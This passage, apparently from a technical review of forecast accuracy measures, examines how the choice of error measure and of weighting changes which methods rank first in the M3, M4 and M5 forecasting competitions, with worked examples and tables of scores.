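The last column assumes that the two products' sales are uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.78, the best forecast of the total is 3.42 for absolute error and 1.67 for percentage error. For squared error it is 4 whatever the correlation.

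The paper disagrees with the forecasting researchers George Athanasopoulos and Nikolaos Kourentzes, who had recommended some measures based on absolute error for such data. It accepts absolute errors only if the predicted distributions are symmetric, which they are not for daily sales of one product in one store. It also questions whether point forecasts always need to add up. Nobody expects 95% quantiles, the levels that sales stay below 95% of the time, to add up, because all the stores are unlikely to have an exceptionally good day at once. In the long term, the paper suggests forecasting the joint distribution of all the series and taking from it whatever number each decision needs. M5 required forecasts to add up, so squared errors were the right choice.

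### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, recommends choosing the error measure before fitting any model. The forecaster first identifies the decision the forecast will support, then the summary of the distribution that decision requires, and then the measure that matches that summary.

Expected sales are a mean, so forecasts of them should be scored with squared errors, using RMSE for a single series or RMSSE for several series on different scales. A budget in money also needs mean forecasts, because its lines have to add up. The scorer should convert the budget errors to dollars before averaging and leave them unscaled, so that an error of $1,000 counts the same in every department.

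Companies often use percentage errors. In a 2007 survey, the most recent that Gneiting collected, 44% of respondents used them and 9% used squared errors. A planner whose bonus depends on MAPE has a reason to forecast low, and low forecasts are a poor basis for a budget.

Stock levels need neither the mean nor the median. Suppose the shop fills its shelf to the same level every morning, loses $5 on each sale it misses and pays $1 for each unit left over at closing time. For the ten days of sales above, the total costs are:

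| Units on the shelf each morning | Total cost over ten days |
|---|---|
| 0 | $50 |
| 1 | $36 |
| 2 | $28 |
| 3 | $26 |
| 4 | $30 |

The best level is 3, three times average sales. It corresponds to a quantile, the level that demand stays within on a chosen share of days, here 5 / (5 + 1), or 83%. The matching measure is the pinball loss, which penalizes forecasts that are too low and too high at different rates, as the shop's costs do. Entrants in the parallel M5 contest had to forecast quantiles, and Kolassa suggests in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* that this may have been many data scientists' first exposure to them.

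A good rank on point accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to stocking. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, applied one stocking rule to forecasts from 38 methods for a spare-parts business and replayed 20,330 real orders, counting an order as filled only if every item was available. The more accurate methods, as measured by a variant of MASE, tended to fill a smaller share of orders (rank correlation −0.555). Google's TimesFM filled 54% of orders, with 0.37 times the stock held under Naive's forecasts. Croston's method, a classical technique for intermittent demand, had one of the worst accuracy scores but filled 86%, with 1.42 times Naive's stock.

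Much of this difference comes from stock levels, because methods that forecast too high leave the business paying for more parts on the shelf. When the researchers gave each method the safety margin that minimised its costs, the correlation shrank to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant.

On a sample of 250 M5 products, the correlation was +0.36. Chin and colleagues used a simpler measure of service for this sample because the M5 data contain no customer orders. However, they added up the sales by month, and only about 5% of the monthly totals in the test period were zero. The result is therefore weak evidence about daily sales of one product in one store, where zeros are far more common.

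Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, simulated stock control on the M5 data with a range of costs. Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost at least as much as losing sales. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not always the best for the retailer, especially for products that sell intermittently and when the retailer could reorder often and receive deliveries quickly.

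## Scoring M3 and M4 again with other measures

The forecasts submitted to M3 and M4 are public, so anyone can score them again with another error measure. Researchers who have done this find that a different measure can easily change which method ranks first, because the leading methods' original scores were close. The overall ranking changes less, except under measures where a few extreme errors determine the average.

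### M3 on nine measures

Theta won M3 on sMAPE. The scores below weight every series equally and come from the archived forecasts of Theta and six entries from commercial software, with ranks in brackets. "B-J automatic" is the ForecastPro program restricted to ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own past values and past forecast errors.

| Entry | sMAPE | MAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
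| Theta | 12.76 (1) | 17.42 (2) | 1.39 (1) |
| ForecastPro | 13.06 (2) | 18.00 (3) | 1.47 (3) |
| ForecastX | 13.09 (3) | 17.35 (1) | 1.42 (2) |
| B-J automatic | 13.72 (4) | 19.13 (5) | 1.54 (5) |
| Autobox2 | 13.82 (5) | 18.23 (4) | 1.51 (4) |
| Autobox1 | 15.20 (6) | 20.36 (7) | 1.69 (7) |
| Autobox3 | 15.46 (7) | 19.31 (6) | 1.57 (6) |

ForecastX ranks first on MAPE, but only by 0.07 percentage points. MAPE favours low forecasts, so ForecastX may have won by forecasting slightly lower than Theta, though the scores alone can't confirm that. The same three entries take the top three places on every measure, and the same two come last.

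Makridakis and Michèle Hibon, who organised M3, used five measures, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page. These were sMAPE, the median of the symmetric percentage errors, the average rank, the share of cases in which a method beat a reference method, and the median ratio of a method's error to that of a naive forecast. Makridakis and Hibon concluded that the ranking of methods varies with the measure, as the 1982 team had found.

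Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, show how much the ranking varies with the measure. They used nine measures to score Naive and the 22 M3 methods with forecasts for every series, over the first six periods of each test period. They then repeated this using averages with a 3% trimming level, which leave out the most extreme errors.

| Error measure | First place | Theta's rank | First place after trimming | Theta's rank after trimming |
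|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ForecastX | 2 | Theta | 1 |
| RMSE | Simple exponential smoothing | 11 | ForecastX | 2 |
| MAPE | ForecastX | 2 | Theta | 1 |
| sMAPE | Theta | 1 | Theta | 1 |
| MASE | Theta | 1 | Theta | 1 |
| MRAE | Naive | 5 | Naive | 8 |
| AvgRelMAE, GMRAE and UMBRAE | Theta | 1 on each | Theta | 1 on each |

The last four measures compare a method's errors with Naive's. MRAE averages the ratio of the two errors over all periods. If Naive misses by 0.1 and another method by 5, the ratio is 50, and a few such periods can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Naive always scores 1 against itself, so it comes first on MRAE although it is last on five of the other measures. AvgRelMAE and GMRAE use geometric means, which reduce the effect of large ratios. UMBRAE, which Chen and colleagues proposed, divides each error by the sum of that error and Naive's, so no single period can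 contribute more than 1.

The RMSE rankings differ from the rest for another reason. RMSE is in the original units, so series with large numbers dominate it. Holt-Winters exponential smoothing had an RMSE of 7,326, more than six times the 1,157 of simple exponential smoothing. After trimming, the gap was only 6%. MASE has the same weakness in a milder form. Autobox2 ranked last of the 23 methods on MASE but sixth after trimming.

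A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Trimming raised the correlation between the RMSE and sMAPE rankings from 0.17 to 0.91, and between the RMSE and MASE rankings from −0.11 to 0.71. A small share of the errors therefore caused much of the difference between the rankings.

The first M competition had the same problem. Robert Fildes and Makridakis showed in *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) that methods did well there on mean squared error solely because of a small number of the 1,001 series. Armstrong and Collopy cite the statistician Chris Chatfield's finding that five series dominated the RMSE rankings in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (1992).

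Scaling the errors doesn't always prevent this. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) reports a nearly constant series of Danish hydroelectric output in a group of 47 electricity series. Its MASE scale was close to zero, so this one series raised the group's mean MASE to around a million for two neural models. Ranks avoid this problem because the worst a method can do on one series is come last.

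### Testing the M3 ranking

A method can rank first by luck. Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005), in *The M3 Competition*, checked the M3 results with multiple comparisons, including a comparison of each method with the best one. Forecasters now call this the MCB test. It ranks the methods on each series, averages each method's ranks over all the series, and puts an interval around each average. If two intervals overlap, the test does not show that the methods differ. *Accuracy of forecasting methods*, on R-bloggers, describes the MCB test as equivalent to the Nemenyi test and as in effect a comparison of median errors.

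With *K* methods and *N* series, two average ranks have to differ by more than

$$q\sqrt{\frac{K(K+1)}{12N}}$$

where *q* comes from a statistical table and grows with the number of methods. For 24 methods, at the usual 5% level, it is about 5.1. With M3's 3,003 series, the required difference is about 0.66 of a rank. With the 111 series of the 1982 sample, it would be about three and a half ranks. For ten methods on M4's 100,000 series it is only 0.04, so even a trivial difference there can be statistically significant. The formula also treats the series as unrelated, which makes the test overconfident if many of them move together.

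Hyndman and Koehler left average ranks out of their comparison in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* because ranks don't show the size of the errors and depend on how many methods take part. Suppose method A beats method B on two series out of three. Their average ranks are 1.33 and 1.67, so A leads. Then two more methods enter, which are worse than both A and B on the first two series, but worse than B and better than A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's average is still 1.67. B now leads, although neither method's forecasts have changed.

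Koning and colleagues found that some M3 methods were significantly more accurate than others, and they confirmed that complex methods were no more accurate than simple ones. They also found significant agreement among the error measures. One conclusion drawn from M3 was that a combination of methods is better than the methods it combines, but they considered this unproven.

Armstrong (2007) rejected the last two findings in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*. He pointed out that Koning and colleagues had asked whether Comb beat even its best component. He argued that a forecaster who doesn't know in advance which component will be best should compare Comb with the typical one, and Comb's error was 4.7% lower than the typical component's. In 30 earlier studies that he summarised, combining forecasts reduced errors by 12.5% on average.

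The scores that Chen and colleagues computed are consistent with both positions. Over the first six periods, Comb has an sMAPE of 12.02. Its three components score 12.05 (flattening trend), 12.68 (no trend) and 13.16 (full trend), an average of 12.63. Comb's error is therefore almost 5% lower than the components' average but practically the same as the best component's. After trimming, the component with a flattening trend scores 10.69 and Comb 10.70.

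The dispute about the measures is similar. Two measures can agree significantly in their rankings and still differ on the most accurate method, because significant agreement means only that the rankings are more alike than unrelated rankings would usually be. For the seven M3 entries in the first table, the rank correlation between sMAPE and MAPE is 0.82, which is significant at the 5% level, yet the two measures have different winners. Armstrong's own evidence was his 1992 study with Collopy, in which the most accurate method varied substantially with the measure, especially when there were few series.

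### Medians instead of means in M4

The official M4 scores are means over 100,000 series, and the errors are very unevenly spread. Smyl's mean sMAPE is 11.374, but his sMAPE is below 6.3 on half of the series. Egrioglu and Fildes argued that the mean is a poor summary of such a distribution and rescored the top ten entries with medians over the series. They also calculated how often each entry forecast the right direction of change and how often it had the lowest sMAPE of the ten.

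| Official rank | Entry | Median sMAPE | Median MASE | OWA from medians | Right direction | Best of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smyl | 6.265 | 0.933 | 0.8048 | 55.8% | 18.5% |
| 2 | Montero-Manso and others | 6.259 | 0.932 | 0.8037 | 55.2% | 11.0% |
| 3 | Pawlikowski and others | 6.361 | 0.927 | 0.8082 | 54.1% | 8.7% |
| 4 | Jaganathan and Prakash | 6.356 | 0.940 | 0.8136 | 54.7% | 7.4% |
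| 5 | Fiorucci and Louzada | 6.303 | 0.948 | 0.8135 | 53.6% | 6.8% |
| 6 | Petropoulos and Svetunkov | 6.355 | 0.949 | 0.8174 | 54.5% | 6.9% |
| 7 | Shaub | 6.490 | 0.979 | 0.8392 | 52.8% | 7.4% |
| 8 | Legaki and Koutsouri | 6.547 | 1.005 | 0.8540 | 51.4% | 8.6% |
| 9 | Card (Castle and colleagues) | 6.670 | 0.975 | 0.8487 | 55.2% | 10.4% |
| 10 | Pedregal and others | 6.536 | 0.983 | 0.8438 | 54.5% | 14.2% |

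Smyl loses first place on all three median scores, but by tiny margins. Pablo Montero-Manso's team, the official runner-up, comes first on median sMAPE, 0.006 percentage points ahead of Smyl, and on OWA, about 0.1% ahead of him. Maciej Pawlikowski's team comes first on median MASE, 0.6% ahead of Smyl.

The broad order hardly changes. The six best entries on the official score are also the six best on each of the three median scores, and sixth and seventh place are clearly separated on OWA. Lower down, the top ten are less clearly separated from the baselines. For example, Card's median sMAPE of 6.670 is worse than Comb's 6.627 and the 6.614 of ETS, an automatic version of exponential smoothing.

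The median results also differ by frequency, and Smyl does not have the best OWA in any of the six groups. Legaki and Koutsouri lead on yearly series, Montero-Manso's team on quarterly and monthly, Pawlikowski's team on weekly and daily, and Card on hourly. Pawlikowski's team has a median MASE of 1.65 on the daily series, where the other nine entries score between 2.3 and 2.5. This daily result probably explains the team's overall lead on median MASE, because it ranks only sixth on the yearly and quarterly series and fourth on the monthly series.

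Egrioglu and Fildes wrote that the rankings "dramatically changed", but the correlations they calculated between the mean and median rankings are fairly high: 0.77 for sMAPE, 0.84 for MASE and above 0.9 for OWA. They marked the correlation for sMAPE on monthly series, 0.745, as statistically insignificant, although with ten methods any correlation above about 0.65 is significant at the 5% level. The weekly and hourly correlations (0.44 and 0.53) are below that threshold, but those groups have only 359 and 414 series.

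The median ignores the size of the errors in the worse half of the series, so skewed errors alone are not a reason to prefer it. Suppose one method has errors of 4, 5, 6, 20 and 30 on five series, and another has 4, 4, 5, 40 and 60. The second has a lower median, 5 against 6, but a higher mean, 22.6 against 13. A company that has to forecast all five series would be better off with the first.

Something similar probably happened in M4. Smyl's official OWA of 0.821 is 2% better than the runner-up's 0.838, but his median results are no better. His advantage must come largely from series on which both had big errors.

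*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) offers some support for this, using measures from finance on M4's 48,000 monthly series. For each series, Goulet Coulombe subtracted a method's error from a benchmark's and treated the difference as the return on an investment. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return by the standard deviation of the returns. A method that gains 0.5 on half of the series and loses 0.3 on the other half has the same average return as one that gains about 0.1 on every series, but a far lower Sharpe ratio. The Sortino ratio counts only the losses as risk.

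The risk-adjusted order of the M4 methods was broadly the same as the order by average MASE. Goulet Coulombe also calculated an "Edge Ratio", which compares how much a method gains when it beats every rival with how much it loses to the best rival the rest of the time. Smyl's method had the highest ratio among the leading entries. It tended to win by larger margins and avoided very bad losses. All the ratios were fairly low because the methods performed so similarly.

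Medians also make it harder to compare results across papers. *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (Cawood and van Zyl, 2022) followed Egrioglu and Fildes in reporting median OWAs for its combinations of M4 forecasts. These scores can't be compared with the winner's official OWA of 0.821. The entries in second to sixth place all have median-based OWAs below 0.821, so each would seem to beat the winner if a researcher mixed the two kinds of score. It is also impossible to calculate an overall median from the medians of the six frequencies, as section 2 did with Card's means.

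### Direction and the number of wins

Card was ninth on the official score but second on direction, just ahead of Montero-Manso's team. The direction ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because all ten entries score between 51.4% and 55.8%, not much better than tossing a coin. The formula also checks whether the forecast and the outcome are on the same side of the previous actual value. After the first period, that value lies in the test period, so the entrants couldn't have known it. When a series doesn't change from one period to the next, the forecast counts as wrong, which may help explain why nine of the ten entries score only about 47% on the daily series.

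Smyl was best of the ten on 18.5% of the series. Pedregal's team, which finished tenth, came second by this count with 14.2%. Counting wins favours unusual methods, because entries that make nearly the same forecasts split the series on which their approach works best. *Correlation analysis of forecasting methods* (2020) found that the M4 top ten tended to make similar errors, largely because many of them combined the same well-known techniques. The count also ignores how large a method's errors are on the series where it isn't best.

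### How much the choice of measure matters

*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, by Koutsandreas and colleagues, found that rankings differed little between measures, especially between measures of the same type (percentage, relative or scaled). This seems to conflict with these re-rankings, but the paper compared methods by average rank, which a few extreme errors can't dominate. Chen and colleagues' M3 rankings also became much more alike once they trimmed the extreme errors.

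*QuitoBench* (2026), a benchmark for newer forecasting models, found a similar pattern on 232,200 test cases. CrossFormer came first on both mean absolute and mean squared error, and the same three models came last on both. Those in second to seventh place moved by up to three positions. Within single test cases, about 86% of model pairs were in the same order on both measures. CrossFormer kept its lead when the measure changed, unlike Smyl on the M4 medians.

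A claim that a method is among the best on M3 or M4 is therefore fairly safe whatever the measure, provided a few extreme series don't decide the average. A method can be called the best only for the measure and the way of averaging used to test it. The six leading M4 entries are within 2% of each other on the median-based OWA, and a new method that beats Smyl's entry by 1% on the official score could easily lose to it on another measure.

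In *Forecasting and loss functions*, Fildes and Makridakis asked whether it matters if a method is fitted to minimise one kind of error and scored on another. They thought it impractical to match the two, because people use the same forecast for many purposes. They also saw little evidence that matching would change how methods compare, and concluded that the mismatch did not affect the results of forecasting competitions.

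*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* treats mismatched training as a more serious problem than their 1988 paper does. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a 1% advantage from matched training would not change the broad order of the M4 entries, though it could still decide first place.

The reassuring results apply mainly to smooth series. For most series in M3 and M4, the best forecasts under different measures are probably similar. On intermittent series, a forecast of zero can score best on MASE but badly on RMSSE, as in the simulation by Ebrahim and colleagues. Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013) argued that almost all known error measures rank forecasters incorrectly on such data. They proposed comparing each forecast with the average demand at the time instead of actual sales. If a product sells one unit a day on average, a forecast of one then has no error, even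 on a day with no sales. But the true average is known only in a simulation, so with real sales the scorer has to estimate it.

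## How the M5 ranking depends on its weights

New error measures changed the M3 and M4 rankings mainly among entries that were almost tied. The M5 ranking also depends on how much weight each of the 42,840 series gets, and other weights would have moved some teams by dozens of places. The organisers published the top 50 teams' scores for each of the 12 aggregation levels, so anyone can work out how the official weights affected the ranking.

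### One series against 30,490

WRMSSE gives each aggregation level one twelfth of the weight, so the single series for total sales counts as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. Levels 1 to 9 get 75% of the weight but contain only 154 series, 0.4% of the series in M5.

Makridakis and colleagues weighted the levels equally because M5 did not focus on any particular business decision, so they saw no obvious reason to favour one level. Ma and Fildes (2021) point out in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition* that, unlike M5, earlier Kaggle contests on retail sales scored only the forecasts for single products in single stores.

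Some levels influenced the ranking more than others despite their equal weights, because the teams' scores differed much more at those levels. Among the top 50 teams, the error on total sales ranged from 0.162 to 0.359, while the error on level 12, the product-store forecasts, ranged only from 0.875 to 0.912. With a weight of one twelfth each, total sales could separate two of these teams by at most 0.016 and level 12 by at most 0.003. The gap in overall score between first and 50th place was 0.056.

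YeonJun Im won by less than 0.008. If his error on total sales had been 0.30 instead of 0.199, with his other scores unchanged, the runner-up, Matthias Anderer, would have won. Seven of the top 50 teams had an error at least that large on total sales, so the error on one series over 28 days could have decided first prize.

### The results level by level

The table shows some of the leading teams and the benchmark ES_bu. Two columns give plain averages of the published scores for those levels.

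| Official place | Team | Overall | Level 1 | Levels 1–9 | Levels 10–12 | Level 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YeonJun Im | 0.520 | 0.199 | 0.385 | 0.926 | 0.884 |
| 2 | Matthias Anderer | 0.528 | 0.186 | 0.383 | 0.965 | 0.907 |
| 3 | mf | 0.536 | 0.236 | 0.410 | 0.914 | 0.875 |
| 6 | wyzJack | 0.544 | 0.248 | 0.421 | 0.915 | 0.875 |
| 8 | SHJ | 0.547 | 0.279 | 0.423 | 0.919 | 0.878 |
| 28 | Daniela A | 0.561 | 0.162 | 0.435 | 0.941 | 0.892 |
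| 48 | golubyatniks | 0.576 | 0.359 | 0.462 | 0.919 | 0.879 |
| – | ES_bu | 0.671 | 0.426 | 0.573 | 0.965 | 0.915 |

Im's overall error was 22.4% lower than that of ES_bu, but the margin was 53% on total sales and only 3.4% at level 12. About 94% of his overall gain came from levels 1 to 9. At levels 10, 11 and 12 he was 13th, 12th and 11th among the top 50 teams. The team golubyatniks, which finished 48th, had lower errors than Im at all three levels.

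Anderer's results are even more uneven. Among the top 50, he ranked first at levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 but 48th, 49th and 48th at levels 10, 11 and 12, where his average score equalled that of ES_bu. On levels 1 to 9 alone, he would have narrowly beaten Im. On levels 10 to 12 alone, the team mf, which averaged 43 neural networks, would have won by a tiny margin. Daniela A, in 28th place, had the best forecast of total sales.

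Most of the top 50 show the same pattern. On average, their errors were 40% lower than ES_bu's at level 1, about 23% lower at levels 5 to 7, and 3% lower at levels 10 to 12. At level 10, which covers each product's sales across all stores, three of them did worse than ES_bu, including Anderer and the team in seventh place.

The weights also affect how the baselines compare. Croston's method, designed for intermittent series, scores 0.926 at level 12, against 1.176 for Seasonal Naive. On total sales, which have a strong weekly cycle, Seasonal Naive scores 0.560 and Croston's method 0.900. Seasonal Naive has the better overall score (0.847 against 0.957), although its error is 27% higher on the series for which retailers use Croston's method.

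ES_bu was the best of the 24 benchmarks overall, but not at every level. At level 12, an average of bottom-up and top-down exponential smoothing did better, scoring 0.905. (A top-down method forecasts total sales and divides the forecast among the products.) Im beat that average by only 2.3%.

### Why the gains are smaller for single products

RMSSE is higher for individual products than for total sales partly because nobody can forecast random variation. Suppose a product's daily sales are independent and always follow the same distribution. The best forecast is the mean, and its expected squared error is the variance. RMSSE scales this error by the average squared change from one day to the next, which is twice the variance because both days vary. Even the best forecast would therefore have an RMSSE of about √(1/2) = 0.71. Total sales have much less random variation relative to their size.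 Most of their daily changes come from the weekly cycle, which a good method can predict, so scores of 0.2 are possible.

Good forecasts for single products also don't guarantee a good forecast for the total. Ma and Fildes split the squared error of a total into the sum of the products' squared errors and a term that depends on whether the products' errors tend to go in the same direction. If a store sells 100 products with a typical error of one unit each, and the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and the typical error on the total is 10 units. If the correlation between any two products' errors is 0.1, the typical error on the total is 33 units, even though the forecasts for single products are just as accurate.

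Ma and Fildes found an extreme example in the official test period. They trained two LightGBM models on all the product-store series, with input variables from Im's solution. As in his solution, one model used its own earlier forecasts as inputs and the other did not.

| LightGBM model | Level 12 | Level 1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its own earlier forecasts | 0.867 | 0.537 | 0.660 |
| Does not | 0.872 | 0.188 | 0.510 |

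The model that did not use its own forecasts as inputs was slightly worse at level 12, but its overall score would have won the competition. The other model would have finished far outside the top 50. M5 teams normally trained their models to reduce errors on single product-store series, which ignores the correlations between errors.

Some teams corrected their totals directly. Anderer, for example, forecast levels 1 to 5 with N-BEATS, a neural network, and multiplied his product forecasts by factors that brought their sums closer to the N-BEATS forecasts. In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021), Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues tested how much such a factor can change a ranking. For each method, they found the single multiplier that would have given the lowest error in the test period, and ranked the corrected forecasts. The correlation between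 the rankings before and after the correction was only 0.62 for total sales (level 1), but 0.98 at level 12. No entrant could have known the best multipliers in advance, but the experiment shows that a small overall bias can decide a team's place at level 1 and hardly matters at level 12.

Makridakis and colleagues suggested using different methods for different levels. Picking the best team's forecasts at each level would have given an overall score of 0.508, 2.3% better than Im's, but the lower-level forecasts would no longer have summed to the higher-level ones. A plain average of the forecasts from the five teams picked this way does sum correctly, and it scored 0.510. Both scores depend on choosing the teams after the results were known.

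### The ranking when every series counts equally

The organisers also ran an MCB test, which compares methods by their average rank over all the series. They ranked the top 50 teams and ES_bu by RMSSE on each of the 42,840 series, without weights. SHJ, DenisKokosinskiy and XueWang had the best average ranks, significantly better than the rest, although they had finished 8th, 10th and 11th in the competition. Im came 13th in this test and Anderer 47th. ES_bu had a better average rank than nine of the top 50 teams, including Anderer. In M4, however, the five most accurate methods were also the five best by average rank.

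Makridakis and colleagues concluded that the winning teams' methods mostly focused on expensive and fast-moving products because those have the largest weights in WRMSSE. The scores by level suggest that the weights of the levels mattered more. The average rank almost entirely measures accuracy on single products, since 99.6% of the series are at levels 10 to 12. The six teams with the best average ranks also have the six best scores over levels 10 to 12, even though those scores include the dollar weights, so ignoring dollar sales made little difference for these teams. They lost places in the official ranking mainly because of their results at levels 1 to 9.

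### Agreement with other error measures

Hewamalage and colleagues ranked the top 50 teams by eight other measures and correlated each ranking with the official one. "Price-weighted" measures use the same weights as WRMSSE. WAPE is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of actual sales in the test period.

| Error measure | Correlation with the official ranking |
|---|---|
| Price-weighted MASE | 0.93 |
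| Mean absolute error | 0.79 |
| RMSSE | 0.73 |
| MASE | 0.70 |
| Price-weighted sMAPE | 0.56 |
| WAPE | 0.54 |
| Price-weighted mean absolute error | 0.50 |
| sMAPE | 0.49 |

Replacing squared errors with absolute errors while keeping the weights changed the ranking only slightly (0.93). On intermittent series, a forecast of zero can win on absolute errors and lose on squared ones. But three quarters of the M5 score comes from levels 1 to 9, where sales are much smoother and the mean and median are probably close together.

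Removing the dollar weights had a larger effect (0.73 for RMSSE), though Hewamalage and colleagues still did not weight every series equally. For RMSSE, MASE, sMAPE and WAPE, they averaged the errors within each level and then across the 12 levels, so total sales still had one twelfth of the weight. A plain average over all the series would have given levels 1 to 9 almost no weight, as in the MCB test.

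sMAPE agrees least with the official ranking. Hewamalage and colleagues' test with multipliers suggests one reason, because at level 12 the best multiplier for sMAPE was zero for every method. Any team could have improved its sMAPE on those series by forecasting that nothing would sell.

The price-weighted absolute error has a low correlation for another reason. It weights series by dollar sales but does not scale the errors, so totals count more because both their weights and their errors are larger. Hewamalage and colleagues consider it a reasonable alternative to WRMSSE because it is easier to interpret and its rankings change less between similar samples of data.

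These correlations may understate the agreement between measures, because all 50 teams did well on WRMSSE and their scores were close together. They also leave out teams that finished below 50th place but would have done well on another measure. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that a correlation is less reliable when either ranking would change on similar data.

### How often the winner beat the benchmark

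Kolassa counted the series on which each leading team had a lower mean squared error than ES_bu. Im beat ES_bu on 58.5% of the series, and Anderer did on 6.7%. ES_bu beat all of the top five teams on 19.3% of the series.

Anderer's figure is low because he submitted only whole numbers. If a product sells 0.4 units a day on average, a forecast of 0 adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the expected squared error, while a forecast of 0.5 adds 0.01. Rounding therefore adds a little error on almost every slow-moving product, so a rough but unrounded forecast does better. Rounding matters less for products that sell several units a day, which tend to have larger dollar weights. This helps explain how Anderer could lose to ES_bu on most series and still have a slightly better score at level 12 (0.907 against 0.915).

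ES_bu was the best method on 19.3% of the series, slightly more than the 16.7% expected for each of six equally good methods with unrelated errors. But the top five teams mostly used similar models, so they split the series that suited those models. The count also doesn't measure how large the errors were.

Only 7.5% of teams beat ES_bu on the official score, and Kolassa suggested, as a provocation, that a newcomer could treat this as their own probability of beating it. He conceded that many teams may have lost interest after their first submission, and he thought Walmart's pricing made its sales unusually easy to forecast with exponential smoothing. A company considering a machine-learning system should still compare it with ES_bu first, since the benchmark takes few resources to run.

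### Which weights suit a retailer

The organisers defended their weights on business grounds. They wanted the series with the highest dollar sales to count most, and they argued that a useful method must be accurate at all aggregation levels. With an unweighted average or a count of wins, thousands of slow-moving products would determine the ranking.

This is a good argument for dollar weights within a level, but a weaker one for giving every level the same weight, because different people use different levels. A manager who sets the company's budget uses levels 1 to 5, while a system that restocks shelves uses level 12. For restocking, the relevant figure is Im's 3.4% advantage over ES_bu, not 22.4%.

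Kolassa doubted that even the 3.4% would reduce stock much. Suppose a shop has run out of a product and can only order it in packs of eight. Forecasts of four and six units then lead to the same order. At a European retailer he worked with, 168 of 929 products came in packs of one, and 381 came in cartons of 12. Makridakis and colleagues cited studies in which small gains in accuracy greatly reduced stock. Kolassa replied that those studies did not apply to daily supermarket restocking, because one used a pharmaceutical company's monthly sales and another dealt with aircraft spare parts.

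Hewamalage and colleagues looked for a compromise by scoring only level 1 (total sales) and level 12 (product-store series) and varying the weight of level 1. With about 5% of the weight on level 1, the ranking of the top 50 was almost as repeatable as with none, and total sales still counted about 1,500 times as much as an average product-store series. Researchers who publish new results on M5 can avoid choosing weights by reporting the score at every level, as the organisers did.

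### The Uncertainty competition

In the parallel contest, teams had to forecast the range of possible sales for the same 42,840 series by submitting nine quantiles for each. *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021) lists these as the median and the pairs that bound the middle 50% (0.25 and 0.75), 67% (0.165 and 0.835), 95% (0.025 and 0.975) and 99% (0.005 and 0.995) of the distribution.

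The official error measure was the weighted scaled pinball loss. If a team's forecast for the 0.975 quantile is 5 units, sales of 7 give a loss of 2 × 0.975 = 1.95, and sales of 3 give a loss of 2 × 0.025 = 0.05. The measure averages these losses over days and quantiles, scales them for each series, and combines the series with weights based on dollar sales, as in the point forecast contest.

A different team, Everyday Low SPLices, won with a score of 0.154, and GoodsForecast came second with 0.159. The University of Nicosia's *M5 conference* page names the winners as David Lander and Russ Wolfinger, who works at the software company SAS. Tree-based methods, especially LightGBM, dominated the top places in both contests, according to *Forecasting with trees* (2021).

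The sixth-place entry used no machine learning. De Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021), in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*, describe how they tracked each product's average sales with exponential smoothing and adjusted it for the day of the week, the time of year, holidays and the days when customers receive SNAP benefits. They modelled variation around that average with a negative binomial distribution, which suits whole-number sales that vary more than a simple random process would produce. They then simulated 10,000 possible futures for each series and took the quantiles from them.

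This entry scored 0.162 overall but was the best of all 909 submissions at level 12, and it had the third-best average rank. As in the point forecast contest, the most accurate method for single products in single stores was not the overall winner. De Rezende and colleagues thought their distribution was less suitable for levels 1 to 9, where sales vary less relative to their average.

The ranking also depends on the measure used for the distributions. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) converted the quantiles of the 50 best teams into full distributions and ranked them with two common measures. The logarithmic loss depends on the forecast's probability density at the actual outcome. The continuous ranked probability (CRP) loss compares the whole cumulative distribution with the outcome. Teams that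 forecast wide ranges ranked higher on the logarithmic loss, and teams that forecast narrow ranges ranked higher on the CRP loss.

Buchweitz and colleagues used normal distributions to show why. If one forecast has twice the true variance and another has half, the logarithmic loss is lower for the one that is too wide, while the CRP loss is lower for the one that is too narrow. Averaging the pinball loss over all possible quantiles gives half the CRP loss, so the official M5 measure, which uses nine quantiles, probably also favours narrow ranges.

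Kolassa objected that the organisers' benchmarks for this contest assumed normally distributed errors, which can produce negative or fractional quantiles for products that sell in whole units. He therefore scored some simple alternatives that produce only whole numbers. The simplest took the quantiles of a series' entire sales history, and another did the same separately for each day of the week. Two others fitted standard count distributions, the Poisson and the zero-inflated negative binomial, to the whole history.

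| Forecast | Level 1 | Level 9 | Level 12 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Rezende and colleagues (sixth place) | 0.081 | 0.175 | 0.264 | 0.162 |
| Past quantiles by weekday | 0.507 | 0.439 | 0.310 | 0.428 |
| Past quantiles | 0.501 | 0.464 | 0.312 | 0.443 |
| Poisson | 1.074 | 0.813 | 0.360 | 0.813 |
| Zero-inflated negative binomial | 3.034 | 0.577 | 0.312 | 1.236 |

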